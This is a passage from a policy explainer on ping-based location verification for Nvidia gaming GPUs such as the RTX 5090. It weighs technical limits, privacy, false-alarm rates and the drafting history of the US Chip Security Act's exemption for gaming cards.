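distance ≤ (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

Each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to about 100 kilometers between the server and the card. The random number stops a smuggler from preparing the response in advance, and the signature stops another computer near the server from responding in the card's place. A nearby computer could pass the number on to a card in China, but that would take at least as long as contacting the card directly.

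Suppose the server is in Singapore and the card is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the card is at most 500 kilometers from the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the card can't be there.

Now suppose the card is in a home where Wi-Fi and a slow broadband connection add 20 milliseconds. The reply takes 25 milliseconds, so the limit grows to 2,500 kilometers and no longer excludes Hainan. Even a server in Kuala Lumpur wouldn't help much, because the home's connection causes most of the delay.

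As long as a card's key stays secret, a smuggler can only make the card look farther from a server than it is, by delaying its replies. A card in Hainan, for example, can't reply to a server in Singapore in much less than 20 milliseconds. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that adding delay widens the area where a chip might be, which is itself a warning sign. This sign works well in a data center, where connections are steady, but in a home the delay might come from someone else streaming a film.

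The server can send many pings and keep the fastest reply, which helps when a connection is busy but not when it is always slow. A reply from a home with high-orbit satellite internet might take 600 milliseconds. With that delay, the card could be up to 60,000 kilometers from the server, which is more than the distance around the Earth.

The distance limit also depends on the assumed signal speed. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster than light travels through fiber, so a cautious regulator would allow 150 kilometers per millisecond of round-trip time. The 5-millisecond reply from Kuala Lumpur would then give a limit of 750 kilometers, which still excludes China.

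Real networks are much slower than light in fiber, which tempts designers to assume a more typical speed. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which that assumption puts a chip that replies in 6 milliseconds within 100 kilometers. At the full speed of light in fiber, the limit would be 600 kilometers. The 100-kilometer estimate is more informative but isn't guaranteed, because a chip with an unusually direct connection could be farther away.

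### Where would home delays matter?

They would matter mostly near China. The table gives approximate straight-line distances and assumes a server in the same city as the card.

| Card's location | Distance to the nearest part of mainland China | Slowest reply that still excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 9,000 km | 90 ms |
| Frankfurt | 5,100 km | 51 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 1,900 km | 19 ms |
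| Seoul | 350 km | 3.5 ms |
| Taipei | 180 km | 1.8 ms |
| Hanoi | 140 km | 1.4 ms |

Almost any American with ordinary broadband would pass. Many honest gamers in Seoul, Taipei and Hanoi would fail, because a home connection can take more than 4 milliseconds just to reach the internet provider. A regulator could accept many false alarms from these places or stop checking homes there. Neither option is attractive, since C4ADS found that restricted chips reach China through Vietnam, among other routes. A data center in Hanoi would be much more likely to pass, because its connections are faster and a landmark could be in the same district.

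### What does CSET recommend?

The most thorough assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organization at Georgetown University. The report covers AI chips in general, not gaming cards, and cautiously favors ping-based checks. It concludes that these checks could produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost," but that their shortcomings have received too little attention.

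CSET judged each method by whether its results can be verified, how accurate and secure it is, and whether it can be repeated. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner interviewed Feldgoise about the results in October. The table combines Feldgoise's answers with reasons specific to gaming cards.

| Method | CSET's verdict | On a gaming card at home |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Meets all four criteria | Impractical for millions of homes |
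| Mailing the chip in | Not secure enough | The owner loses the card for days |
| Video inspection | Not secure enough | The owner has to show a stranger the inside of the PC |
| Inventory software | Not secure enough | Most owners keep no inventory |
| Satellite positioning | Not secure enough | Cards have no receiver, and reception indoors is poor |
| Tracing the network connection | Not secure enough | Virtual private networks (VPNs) and shared addresses mislead it |
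| Ping-based check | Meets all four criteria | Works if the connection is fast enough |

CSET compared pings with inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result is strong, but simulations depend on what their designers assume about smugglers, and nobody knows how many chips are missing. CSET still wants a small number of physical inspections to follow up on suspicious pings.

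Earlier cost estimates were very low. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a Washington think tank, estimated that a ping-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. This is believable for the pings alone, because if 20 million gaming cards each answered ten pings a day, the servers would handle only about 2,300 pings a second on average. But keeping track of where chips should be, investigating alarms and helping people whose cards fail the check for no good reason would cost far more.

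CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light in fiber travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. An accuracy of 20 miles is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart, but a check on a gaming card would usually need to identify only the country.

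A more basic limit is that a ping doesn't show who is using a chip. Export rules can restrict where a chip is, who has it and what they do with it, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats verifying each as a separate problem. Pings help only with location. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which might be serving an American company's customers in the region or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that tracking chips isn't feasible at scale. I think that goes too far, because catching chips in the wrong country is still useful. But a ping also wouldn't show who is using a gaming card that its owner rents out online.

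CSET recommends that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, let companies start with whichever qualifying method they prefer. After a trial period, BIS could require the methods that worked best. CSET also wants a BIS-certified third party to run the servers, since a chip company has a commercial reason to avoid identifying its customers as smugglers.

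### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a monitoring service for data centers, Fleet Intelligence, that can help establish where its chips are. The service was optional when Nvidia described it in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* said this might limit its use against smuggling, which is almost certainly right, because a smuggler has no reason to install it.

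The customer installs a program on each server. The program sends data such as power use, temperature and faults to Nvidia's cloud service, where the customer can see all its servers on one dashboard. Nvidia publishes the program's source code, offers the service for free and says the program can't change a server's settings.

The service also uses attestation, much as a PC with a TPM does. Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the graphics processor signs measurements of its firmware and configuration, and an Nvidia server returns a pass or fail result.

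A pass shows that the processor is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not where the processor is. The software would use the time it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers to determine location, according to a Reuters report that TechInformed summarized before the release. The dashboard can also group machines by the site where the customer enrolled them, but that relies on the customer enrolling them honestly.

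On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that rent out AI chips over the internet) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia said that the service covered over 100,000 data center processors and would let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

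Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia's announcement didn't give a start date, list the chips covered or explain what would happen to a company that declined. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* suggests a possible penalty, relaying a report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to qualify as official Nvidia partners. Losing that status would hurt a neocloud, which depends on Nvidia for its next order of chips, but someone who buys one graphics card every five years has no such relationship to protect.

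### What can GeForce cards already do?

Nvidia's driver already gives every GeForce card a long identifying code that ordinary programs can read, which is useful for telling apart two cards in the same PC. Like the Pentium III serial number, the code is easy to fake. The board also has a printed serial number, but it is mainly for warranty claims, and smugglers sometimes leave the board behind.

GeForce cards also contain secret keys for HDCP, the copy protection on video cables, which uses them to set up a shared code with the screen. Since the later GTX 900 series, the cards have also required Nvidia's signature on important firmware before running it. So gaming cards already have locked parts that their owners can't inspect, and hardly anyone chooses a card on this basis. But neither function lets a remote server check which card it is connected to.

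Location verification requires attestation, which Nvidia's documents describe for data center products. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service supports attestation on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The GeForce RTX 50 series is also Blackwell, but Nvidia specifies data center hardware, and the instructions in *RPM Installation* require the data center driver. Even Hopper data center chips, the generation before Blackwell, can use the service only without attestation.

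The RTX 5090 may have more of the hardware needed for location verification than Nvidia lets owners use. It has the same processor design as the RTX PRO 6000, and Nvidia advertises a root of trust on the server version of that card. Nvidia may have left the relevant parts of the 5090 switched off, or never given each card the certificate it would need, but it hasn't said publicly which.

If the cards people already own each have a unique signing key, a driver update might be able to turn attestation on. If they don't, an update can't add a trustworthy key, because a key that arrives as software can be copied to another machine. Ping-based checks would then start with new cards, and most gamers wouldn't have one for many years.

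Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract even a key stored inside the processor, and another machine could then answer the pings. They propose recognizing a processor by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their early version re-identified up to 100% of processors, but only in small tests, and telling millions of nearly identical gaming cards apart would be much harder. Privacy campaigners probably wouldn't like a fingerprint either, because it could still identify a card whose owner had turned off every other identifier.

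Nvidia's engineers seem to consider location checks on AI chips feasible. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, recalled them saying "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster said they never put it in writing. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions that researchers have also demonstrated a delay-based check on Nvidia's H100 data center chip. Neither Foster's account nor the demonstration is evidence that the system would work on a gaming PC at home.

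### What changes in a home?

The main difference from data center chips is that a failure to respond is much weaker evidence of smuggling. A data center that rents out chips has to be online to make money, so a chip that stops responding is a good reason to call the operator. A gaming card might stop responding because its owner is on vacation, plays offline, has sold the PC or has put the old card in a drawer. A smuggled card in a Chinese server with no internet connection would look the same.

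Home routers also normally block unsolicited incoming messages, so the landmark couldn't start the check by pinging the card. Software on the PC would have to contact the landmark first, which would let the owner, or a smuggler, control whether and when the check happens.

Internet addresses can't reliably show where a card is. Providers reassign them, and some share one address among many households. A gamer in Kuala Lumpur who uses a VPN to watch British television may appear to be in London. The VPN would also send each ping on a long detour, and the delay would make it impossible to rule out that the card is in China, even if it never left Malaysia.

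Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* discusses how a data center can partly make up for a bad ping by comparing chips with their neighbors. If a thousand chips in one building answer quickly and one doesn't, the problem is probably with that chip. Most gaming PCs have only one graphics card, so there are no neighboring cards to compare it with.

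Travel is unlikely to be a major problem, because people seldom take a desktop PC on a trip and the laptop version of the RTX 5090 is a slower chip that scores below the US export limit. Moving abroad is a more realistic problem. A Chinese student in California who graduates and ships a gaming PC home may well need an export license, but is hardly the kind of smuggler that the controls are meant to stop. Pings from the student's card would look the same as pings from a smuggled one.

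Resale creates a trade-off between privacy and usefulness in location verification. CSET recommends that one organization know the intended location of every chip, even after several resales. For data center chips, that means keeping records about companies, but for gaming cards it would mean keeping a register of private individuals, who would have to update it whenever they sold a card to a friend or on eBay. Many would forget, and each missed update could cause an alarm.

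A simpler rule would let a card be anywhere except a restricted country. Nobody would have to register, and someone who moved from Texas to Spain could ignore the system. But an alarm would show only that a particular card seems to be in China. To find out who sent it there, investigators would need shops to record each card's identity when they sell it, which Micro Center's form reportedly doesn't do.

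### Who would hold the data?

Somebody would have a record of when each card answered a ping and roughly where it was. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location verification, argues that the privacy risk is small because pings don't reveal what a chip is calculating, and companies such as Nvidia already collect more detailed information about their customers' chips, including power use and temperature.

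This answer works well for data centers but less well for homes. Temperature readings from a company's server aren't personal data, but a record of when someone's gaming PC was on shows when that person was probably at home. The landmark also needs the PC's internet address, or at least its VPN's, to reply. Direct Anonymous Attestation could hide which card was responding, but the address would often still point to one household.

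The operator could limit the damage by storing as little as possible. A server could calculate that a card is outside China, record only that result, and delete the time, address and distance. CSET's proposal to put a third party in charge would also keep the records away from Nvidia, which might otherwise use them for marketing. Buyers would still have to trust a third party that most of them had never heard of.

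### Most alarms would be false

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if very few cards have been smuggled. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 20 million gaming cards take part and 20,000 of them have been smuggled to China. If the check catches 90% of the smuggled cards and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 18,000 smuggled cards and about 200,000 that belong to honest owners.

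| | Cards | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted | 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 |
| Not diverted | 19,980,000 | 1% | 199,800 |
| Total | 20,000,000 | | 217,800 |

About 8% of the alarms would be real. Spending one hour on every alarm would take an investigator about 105 years of full-time work. BIS already had extremely limited resources for catching smugglers, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

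These results depend heavily on how common smuggling is. If 5% of the cards had been diverted instead of 0.1%, the same check would raise about 1.1 million alarms, and 83% of them would be real. Location verification is therefore most useful for the groups of chips smugglers most want. Checking only the RTX 5090 would be better than checking every GeForce card, because people training AI models have little interest in old mid-range cards.

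Repeating the check would help in some cases, but false alarms wouldn't be completely random. A gamer in Hanoi with slow broadband might fail every time. Requiring two failures in a row would cut the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% only if false alarms were completely random. In that case, there would be about 2,000 false alarms, and almost 90% of the alarms would be real even if the second check also missed a tenth of the diverted cards.

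How the system treated cards that didn't report their location would also matter. If 2% of honest owners kept their PCs offline and the system treated that as suspicious, it would add roughly 400,000 false alarms. If the system ignored offline cards, smugglers could keep theirs offline with little inconvenience, because running AI models doesn't require an internet connection.

Investigators could look for patterns among alarms instead of pursuing each one separately. If two hundred cards stopped responding in Nevada and later responded from the same address in Shenzhen, that would be an excellent lead, while one card in Seoul that responded slowly could safely be ignored. The check could help expose large smuggling operations, but it would be poor evidence against any one owner.

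### Three possible designs

What an owner would notice depends less on the pings than on what happens when a card doesn't pass.

| Design | What an honest owner would notice | What a smuggler could do | Effect of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in software | An offer to install it | Decline | Perhaps an email |
| Silent check in the driver | Probably nothing, until somebody publicizes it | Stay offline or avoid the driver | An entry in a database, perhaps an inquiry |
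| Check needed for full performance | A slow card if the check fails | Try to fake a pass, or accept a slow card | A slow card and a call to customer support |

Gamers would object least to opt-in software, but it would also be the least useful option for regulators. Fleet Intelligence began as opt-in software. Nvidia could offer rewards for installing it, such as a longer warranty or a free game, and many people would probably accept. But if 10 million honest owners proved that their cards were in Ohio or Spain, regulators would at most have fewer cards to worry about, and they still wouldn't know where the missing ones were.

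A silent check would reach far more cards, because most gamers install Nvidia's driver sooner or later. It would cost little and wouldn't interrupt games. But it would be very hard to keep secret, since enthusiasts routinely examine what their drivers send over the internet, so Nvidia would be wise to announce it first. In Europe it may have to, because EU privacy law generally requires consent before a company reads information from someone's device, unless a service the person asked for needs it.

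Of these designs, only one that required the check for full performance would make a smuggled card less valuable. The card might run at full speed for 30 days after each successful ping and then slow down until the next one. IAPS suggested in 2024 that regulators might eventually be able to throttle chips in restricted places or lock them remotely. But at the assumed 1% false alarm rate, nearly 200,000 honest gamers would have their cards slowed. Cards would also slow down for anyone whose internet was down for more than a month, and for everyone if the landmarks shut down permanently.

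Nvidia might try to slow down only AI work, as it once slowed down only Ethereum mining. That would be difficult because games now use AI too, and DLSS runs on the same parts of the card as a language model. A limit on very long AI jobs might spare most games, but it would affect hobbyists who train small models at home, and smugglers might get around it by splitting long jobs into short ones.

However, the performance design could be the best for privacy. A silent check only helps investigators if it records which card was where. If the card enforces the rule itself, the server only needs to confirm that some genuine card is close enough and send back permission to keep running. It doesn't need to identify the card, and it can delete the record immediately. Owners who mainly dislike being tracked might therefore prefer this design, though those more concerned about being locked out would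 hate it.

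## How did gaming cards come to be exempt from the US chip-tracking bill?

The Chip Security Act had an exemption for gaming cards by July 15, 2025, two months after its sponsors introduced it. The drafts don't show who asked for the exemption. Consumer pressure almost certainly wasn't the reason, because there is no sign that gamers knew the first version covered their cards. The draft that added the exemption also dealt with several of the chip industry's complaints. The sponsors probably didn't mind exempting gaming cards, because they were only trying to stop AI chips from being smuggled.

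### The first version covered the fastest gaming cards

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. A bipartisan group of eight House members, led by Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga, followed on May 15. Reuters (2025) reported that they were responding to evidence that export-controlled AI chips were still reaching China.

Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* gave the Commerce Department 180 days to start requiring location verification on certain chips, and products containing them, before export. It identified both by their categories in the US export rules. The RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 are fast enough to fall into those categories, and the text made no exception for gaming.

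For gamers, the bill would have gone further than the export rules do. A German shop can import a 5090 without a US license, but the bill applied to exports to every foreign country, so the shop's cards would have needed location verification too. Most affected gamers would have lived outside the US and had no vote there. American shops could have kept selling cards without the feature, although Nvidia might have found it simpler to make one version for everybody.

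Commerce might have struggled to apply the rule to gaming cards. The bill required techniques that were feasible on the day it became law, and GeForce cards don't appear to offer the attestation that a trustworthy location check needs. It was unclear from the text what would happen to a covered product if no technique was feasible.

The first version could also have led to a remote lock, a harsher measure than tracking. It would have required Commerce to study "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally obtained chips, and then to require any mechanism it judged appropriate within two years. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and one of the original sponsors, had wanted a lock from the start. Shortly before the bill came out, Reuters reported that he planned to make regulators write rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting.

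### The exemption appears

The earliest dated text with the exemption is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a proposed replacement for the whole bill. It let Commerce adjust the list of covered products so that the rules applied only to those "marketed for artificial intelligence datacenter use." Under a separate clause, the bill did not direct Commerce to require tracking on any other products.

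The July draft made several other changes:

- It doubled the deadline to one year.
- It let exporters comply without pings, for example through inspections, or through a US company certifying that it still controlled all its chips.
- It did not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area) or location checks built into the hardware.
- It left out companies that only manufacture chips for others.
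- It let Commerce waive the requirements in some cases if foreign competitors' chips were undermining them.

Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a draft from August 29 meant for that year's defense bill, kept the exemption and dropped the study of ways to modify illegally obtained chips. The draft was clearly unfinished, since it still contained a drafter's question about what record the exporters were supposed to keep. The chip-tracking bill didn't become law that year.

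On June 28, 2026, Huizenga offered the next detailed version of the bill as an amendment to the House's new defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) made the exemption firmer by writing it into the definition of a covered chip, which leaves out products "not designed or marketed for use in a data center." Commerce would also have to keep revising the list of covered products so that it included only data center products.

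| | May 2025 | July 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top gaming cards | Covered | Exempt | Exempt, by definition |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year, with a study first |
| Can inspections replace pings? | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
| Kill switches | Study of ways to modify illegally obtained chips | Commerce not directed to require them | Commerce not directed to require them |
| Hardware changes | Commerce could require them | No required hardware-based location check | No required physical changes |
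| Chips inside the US | No explicit exclusion | No explicit exclusion | Excluded |

The June amendment's wording on hardware is slightly weaker than it looks. The July draft ruled out any instruction to require a hardware-based location check, but the June amendment rules out only an instruction to require physical changes. Commerce could therefore require a check that used secret keys already inside a chip, and Nvidia's newest data center chips have such keys.

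The clause on kill switches is also narrower than a ban. It only prevents anyone from reading the bill as an order to require them. Another clause preserves Commerce's existing powers under export law, so the bill wouldn't stop Commerce from demanding a remote lock if it believed those powers allowed it to.

In other respects the bill became less strict. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 required chip security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable," according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The June amendment requires them only as far as they are consistent with Commerce's own recommendations, which Commerce would have seven months to write. It also lets Commerce waive any requirement that unduly burdens American competitiveness, if its other export powers haven't dealt with foreign competition.

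### Who asked for it?

Gamers are the least likely to have won the exemption, because they probably didn't know the bill applied to their cards. When Foster's plan became public, PC Gamer's *One US politician wants to add trackers to Nvidia's GPUs* said it was about AI chips and had nothing to do with PC gaming. That fairly described Foster's aim, but the bill that followed would have covered the 5090. There is no sign of a petition from card owners, or of a digital rights campaign like the one against the Pentium III serial number.

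The timing also rules out some of the better-known public objections as causes of the exemption. China questioned Nvidia about alleged backdoors at the end of July 2025, and Nvidia published its statement against kill switches in August, both after the draft. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, including Nvidia, opposed the bill in a letter in March 2026, when the exemption was already eight months old. Any of them could have raised the matter privately before the draft.

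Circumstantial evidence suggests industry had some influence on the July draft. Chip designers would have welcomed a longer deadline and no required hardware changes, and manufacturers would have welcomed an exemption for companies that don't design chips. Big American cloud companies could benefit from being allowed to certify their own chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the sponsors' side as stressing the bill's narrow scope "amid mounting industry concerns." But this isn't evidence that any company specifically asked for gaming cards to be left out. Rehman assumes, without offering evidence, that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines.

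The sponsors also had their own reasons to exempt gaming cards. Their public statements were about AI chips, and the biggest known smuggling cases involve expensive servers. According to CSIS, supporters said the bill had always been limited to data center chips. That was their aim, but the May text also covered a few gaming cards. A drafter who used export categories as a convenient way to describe AI chips could easily have overlooked them.

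The wording may have come from the export rules, which since October 2023 have treated slower gaming cards more leniently than comparable chips "designed or marketed" for data centers. Another bill, the SAFE Chips Act, would limit the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD can sell to US adversaries. It also leaves out gaming hardware not designed or marketed for data centers, according to 3DTested. The exemption therefore looks standard for a chip bill and wouldn't have required a special campaign.

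There was also a good practical reason for the exemption, whether or not the drafters considered it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would need about ten full-time employees at Commerce, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. In the earlier example of 20 million gaming cards, handling the alarms alone would have taken ten people more than a decade.

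Most likely, the sponsors wanted to track data center chips, heard complaints about the bill's scope, and narrowed it because doing so didn't interfere with their goal. A letter from before July 15, 2025 asking for the exemption, or an account from someone who worked on the draft, would be much better evidence. Lobbying reports probably wouldn't settle the question, because they name the bills a company lobbied on but don't have to list the changes it wanted.

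### What did Nvidia object to?

Nvidia's best-known statement was an August 2025 blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber. He wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches or backdoors and shouldn't have any, because hackers could exploit a weakness built in for governments. In the title, he also ruled out spyware. But he accepted optional software that the user controls, such as features for finding or erasing a lost phone.

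This is a strong argument against a remote lock, because somebody who stole the unlocking key or found a flaw in the lock might be able to disable many chips at once. It is much weaker against a check that only reports a chip's location. The bill had never directed Commerce to require a kill switch, and by the time Reber's post came out, the House draft had a clause making this explicit. The argument therefore applies more to Foster's original idea than to the bill.

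Nvidia may also have taken different positions on feasibility in public and in private. Foster said Nvidia representatives had privately called the tracking feasible, but the company didn't respond when MIT Technology Review asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America. In its letter, the SIA called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

Foster has an interest in making the bill look practical, but some other evidence supports the account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop." Nvidia has since required some foreign cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence monitoring service. Tracking data center chips seems feasible if Nvidia already offers a way to do much of it, though Nvidia could still object to the government deciding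 how it is done.

CSIS found in 2025 that Nvidia, AMD and Intel had neither endorsed the bill nor openly opposed it. An industry association can take a firmer position than its members, who have to deal with Commerce over export licenses. The main public arguments from Nvidia and the SIA were about security, feasibility and sales abroad, and none depended on protecting gamers.

### What did critics and supporters say?

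The critics described by CSIS thought smugglers could fool a location check, for example by using VPNs or adding delays. This is a better argument against checks that rely on internet addresses than against checks that time a chip's replies, because adding a delay can't make a chip look closer. Critics also pointed out that data centers don't run all their chips at once and that some keep theirs off the internet for security, so a missing reply isn't proof of smuggling.

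Another objection was cost. CSIS estimates that a worldwide network of 100 to 500 timing servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. It also estimates that designing a leading AI processor costs more than $500 million, so the servers would be a relatively small expense. Staff to handle audits and investigate problems would cost extra.

Critics had a better case against the original six-month deadline, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. The July draft mostly addressed this objection by allowing a year and not directing Commerce to require new hardware. CSIS doesn't fully separate the two versions, since it describes the six-month deadline alongside the exemption for consumer products.

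The most serious objection was that foreign buyers would stop trusting American chips. CSIS compares the bill with the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which would have encrypted people's communications while giving the US government access to the keys. Foreign companies advertised their products as more private alternatives. The comparison is imperfect, because a ping reveals roughly where a chip is but not what its owner does with it. But a foreign buyer may worry as much about what an American company could add later as about the ping itself.

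Three days after the July draft, the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank that supported the bill, replied to opponents. Its paper *The Chip Security Act* (2025) denies that the bill called for GPS tracking, geofencing or kill switches. That was accurate for the new draft. The May text hadn't required any of these either, but it had asked Commerce to study ways of modifying illegally obtained chips and then require those it thought appropriate, so people had some reason to worry about a lock.

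The foundation also argued that tracking could help exports, because the US could let more countries have chips if it were more confident that they were staying with approved buyers. The bill would similarly require Commerce to consider looser export rules for chips with security mechanisms. Honest foreign data center operators might willingly accept location checks in return for faster deliveries. Gamers in Germany wouldn't benefit, because they can already buy a 5090 without a US license.

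The CAIS Action Fund accused trade associations of setting an impossible test by demanding proof that the technology worked worldwide before the government required it, while opposing the requirement that would lead companies to deploy it worldwide. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the technology would work at that scale. The June amendment takes a middle course by making Commerce assess the options before it writes a rule.

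Some people thought the bill didn't go far enough. Rehman, who has no legal background, pointed out that "periodic" inspections could be announced in advance, so a company could hide evidence before the inspectors arrived. Commerce could fix this when it writes the rules. The June text would also let a company satisfy the rules with "attestations," meaning the company's own statements that its chips are accounted for. These are different from signed statements produced by the chips, and much easier to get wrong.

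### China's objections

In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a data center chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could be tracked or remotely disabled. Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor.

A tracking requirement wasn't yet law, but discussion of one had already given China a reason to question a chip that Nvidia was allowed to sell there. This supports the critics' point about trust. China's questions aren't independent evidence of a backdoor, because China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

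A year later, China objected to the legislation directly, in response to a plan to put three export control measures, including the Chip Security Act, into the defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China's public objections have been about AI chips and trade. If American lawmakers were choosing whether to cover gaming cards, a complaint from Beijing would probably have done little to persuade them to leave the cards out.

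### Where is the bill now?

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. The week before, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had added urgency. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, said the US needed confidence that exported chips wouldn't end up with the Chinese military.

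The bill had strong support from both parties, though reports differ on the committee vote. Bloomberg Government described a voice vote, while Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gave the result as 42 to 0.

Cotton and Huizenga, who sponsored the bill, wrote a letter asking for some of its measures to begin before it passed, including technical methods to stop the diversion of advanced chips. They conceded that no tool was foolproof but argued that with such methods American companies could sell abroad with more confidence.

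Adding the chip-tracking bill to the defense bill gives it a much better chance of passing, because Congress passes a defense bill every year. The House approved its version of the defense bill on July 22, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The House and Senate then had to agree on a common text.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed including the chip measures in the defense bill. Politico called his endorsement significant (quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to it.

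Congress hadn't released the final defense bill as of December 4, so the June amendment was still the best available guide to its contents. The exemption had been in the July 2025, August 2025 and June 2026 drafts, and nobody was publicly campaigning to remove it. It will probably survive, but a small change to the definition of a covered chip could still bring the fastest gaming cards back under the tracking requirement.

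One of the other two measures, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar Nvidia from selling China chips as capable as its Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. The RTX 50 gaming cards also use Blackwell chips, so that bill's definitions could matter to gamers in China too.

### The gap for the RTX 5090

If the June wording becomes law, exporting a 5090 to China will still require a license, but the tracking rule won't require a check on where the card goes. An exporter could legally send a thousand 5090s to Malaysia, and if somebody then smuggled them into China, no location check under this bill would detect it.

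The exemption depends on how the manufacturer designs and markets a product, so 5090s wouldn't count as data center products even if a Chinese company filled a data center with them. Nvidia could also point out that it changed its GeForce driver license in 2017 to forbid most data center uses. Many buyers may ignore that condition, but it supports Nvidia's claim that it sells the cards for other purposes.

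Workstation cards could be harder to classify. The RTX PRO 6000 comes in workstation and server versions, both with the same processor design and 96 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as a 5090. The server version is clearly for data centers. If Commerce decided that the workstation version wasn't, it would probably give AI chip smugglers a more useful loophole than any GeForce card.

The gap would help smugglers most if tracking made data center chips harder to steal or divert. Matching the memory of one H200 would take five 5090s. At the autumn 2026 price of more than $7,000 each, they would cost over $35,000, while Chinese universities and institutes paid an average of about $30,000 for a restricted chip. On paper, the five cards would have about twice the H200's processing performance, but they would use roughly four times as much power and lack its fast links to other chips. Some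 people running AI models might accept those drawbacks, but a company training a very large model would have a much stronger reason to keep looking for data center chips.

The exclusion for chips inside the US leaves another gap, which affects data center chips too. A smuggler could buy a server from a dealer in the US, where the tracking rule doesn't apply, and secretly ship it abroad. The rule would require a security mechanism once the server left the country, but the smuggler would be very unlikely to install one. Tracking would detect the server only if Nvidia or the server's maker had already included a working check in the machines they sell to Americans.

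Foster wants to close some of these gaps. Newsroom America reports that he plans a stricter bill in the new year that would require advanced graphics processors to have a license to operate and to verify it before connecting. If that bill defined "advanced" by performance alone, it could cover the 5090 again, because the Chip Security Act's exemption for gaming cards wouldn't automatically apply.
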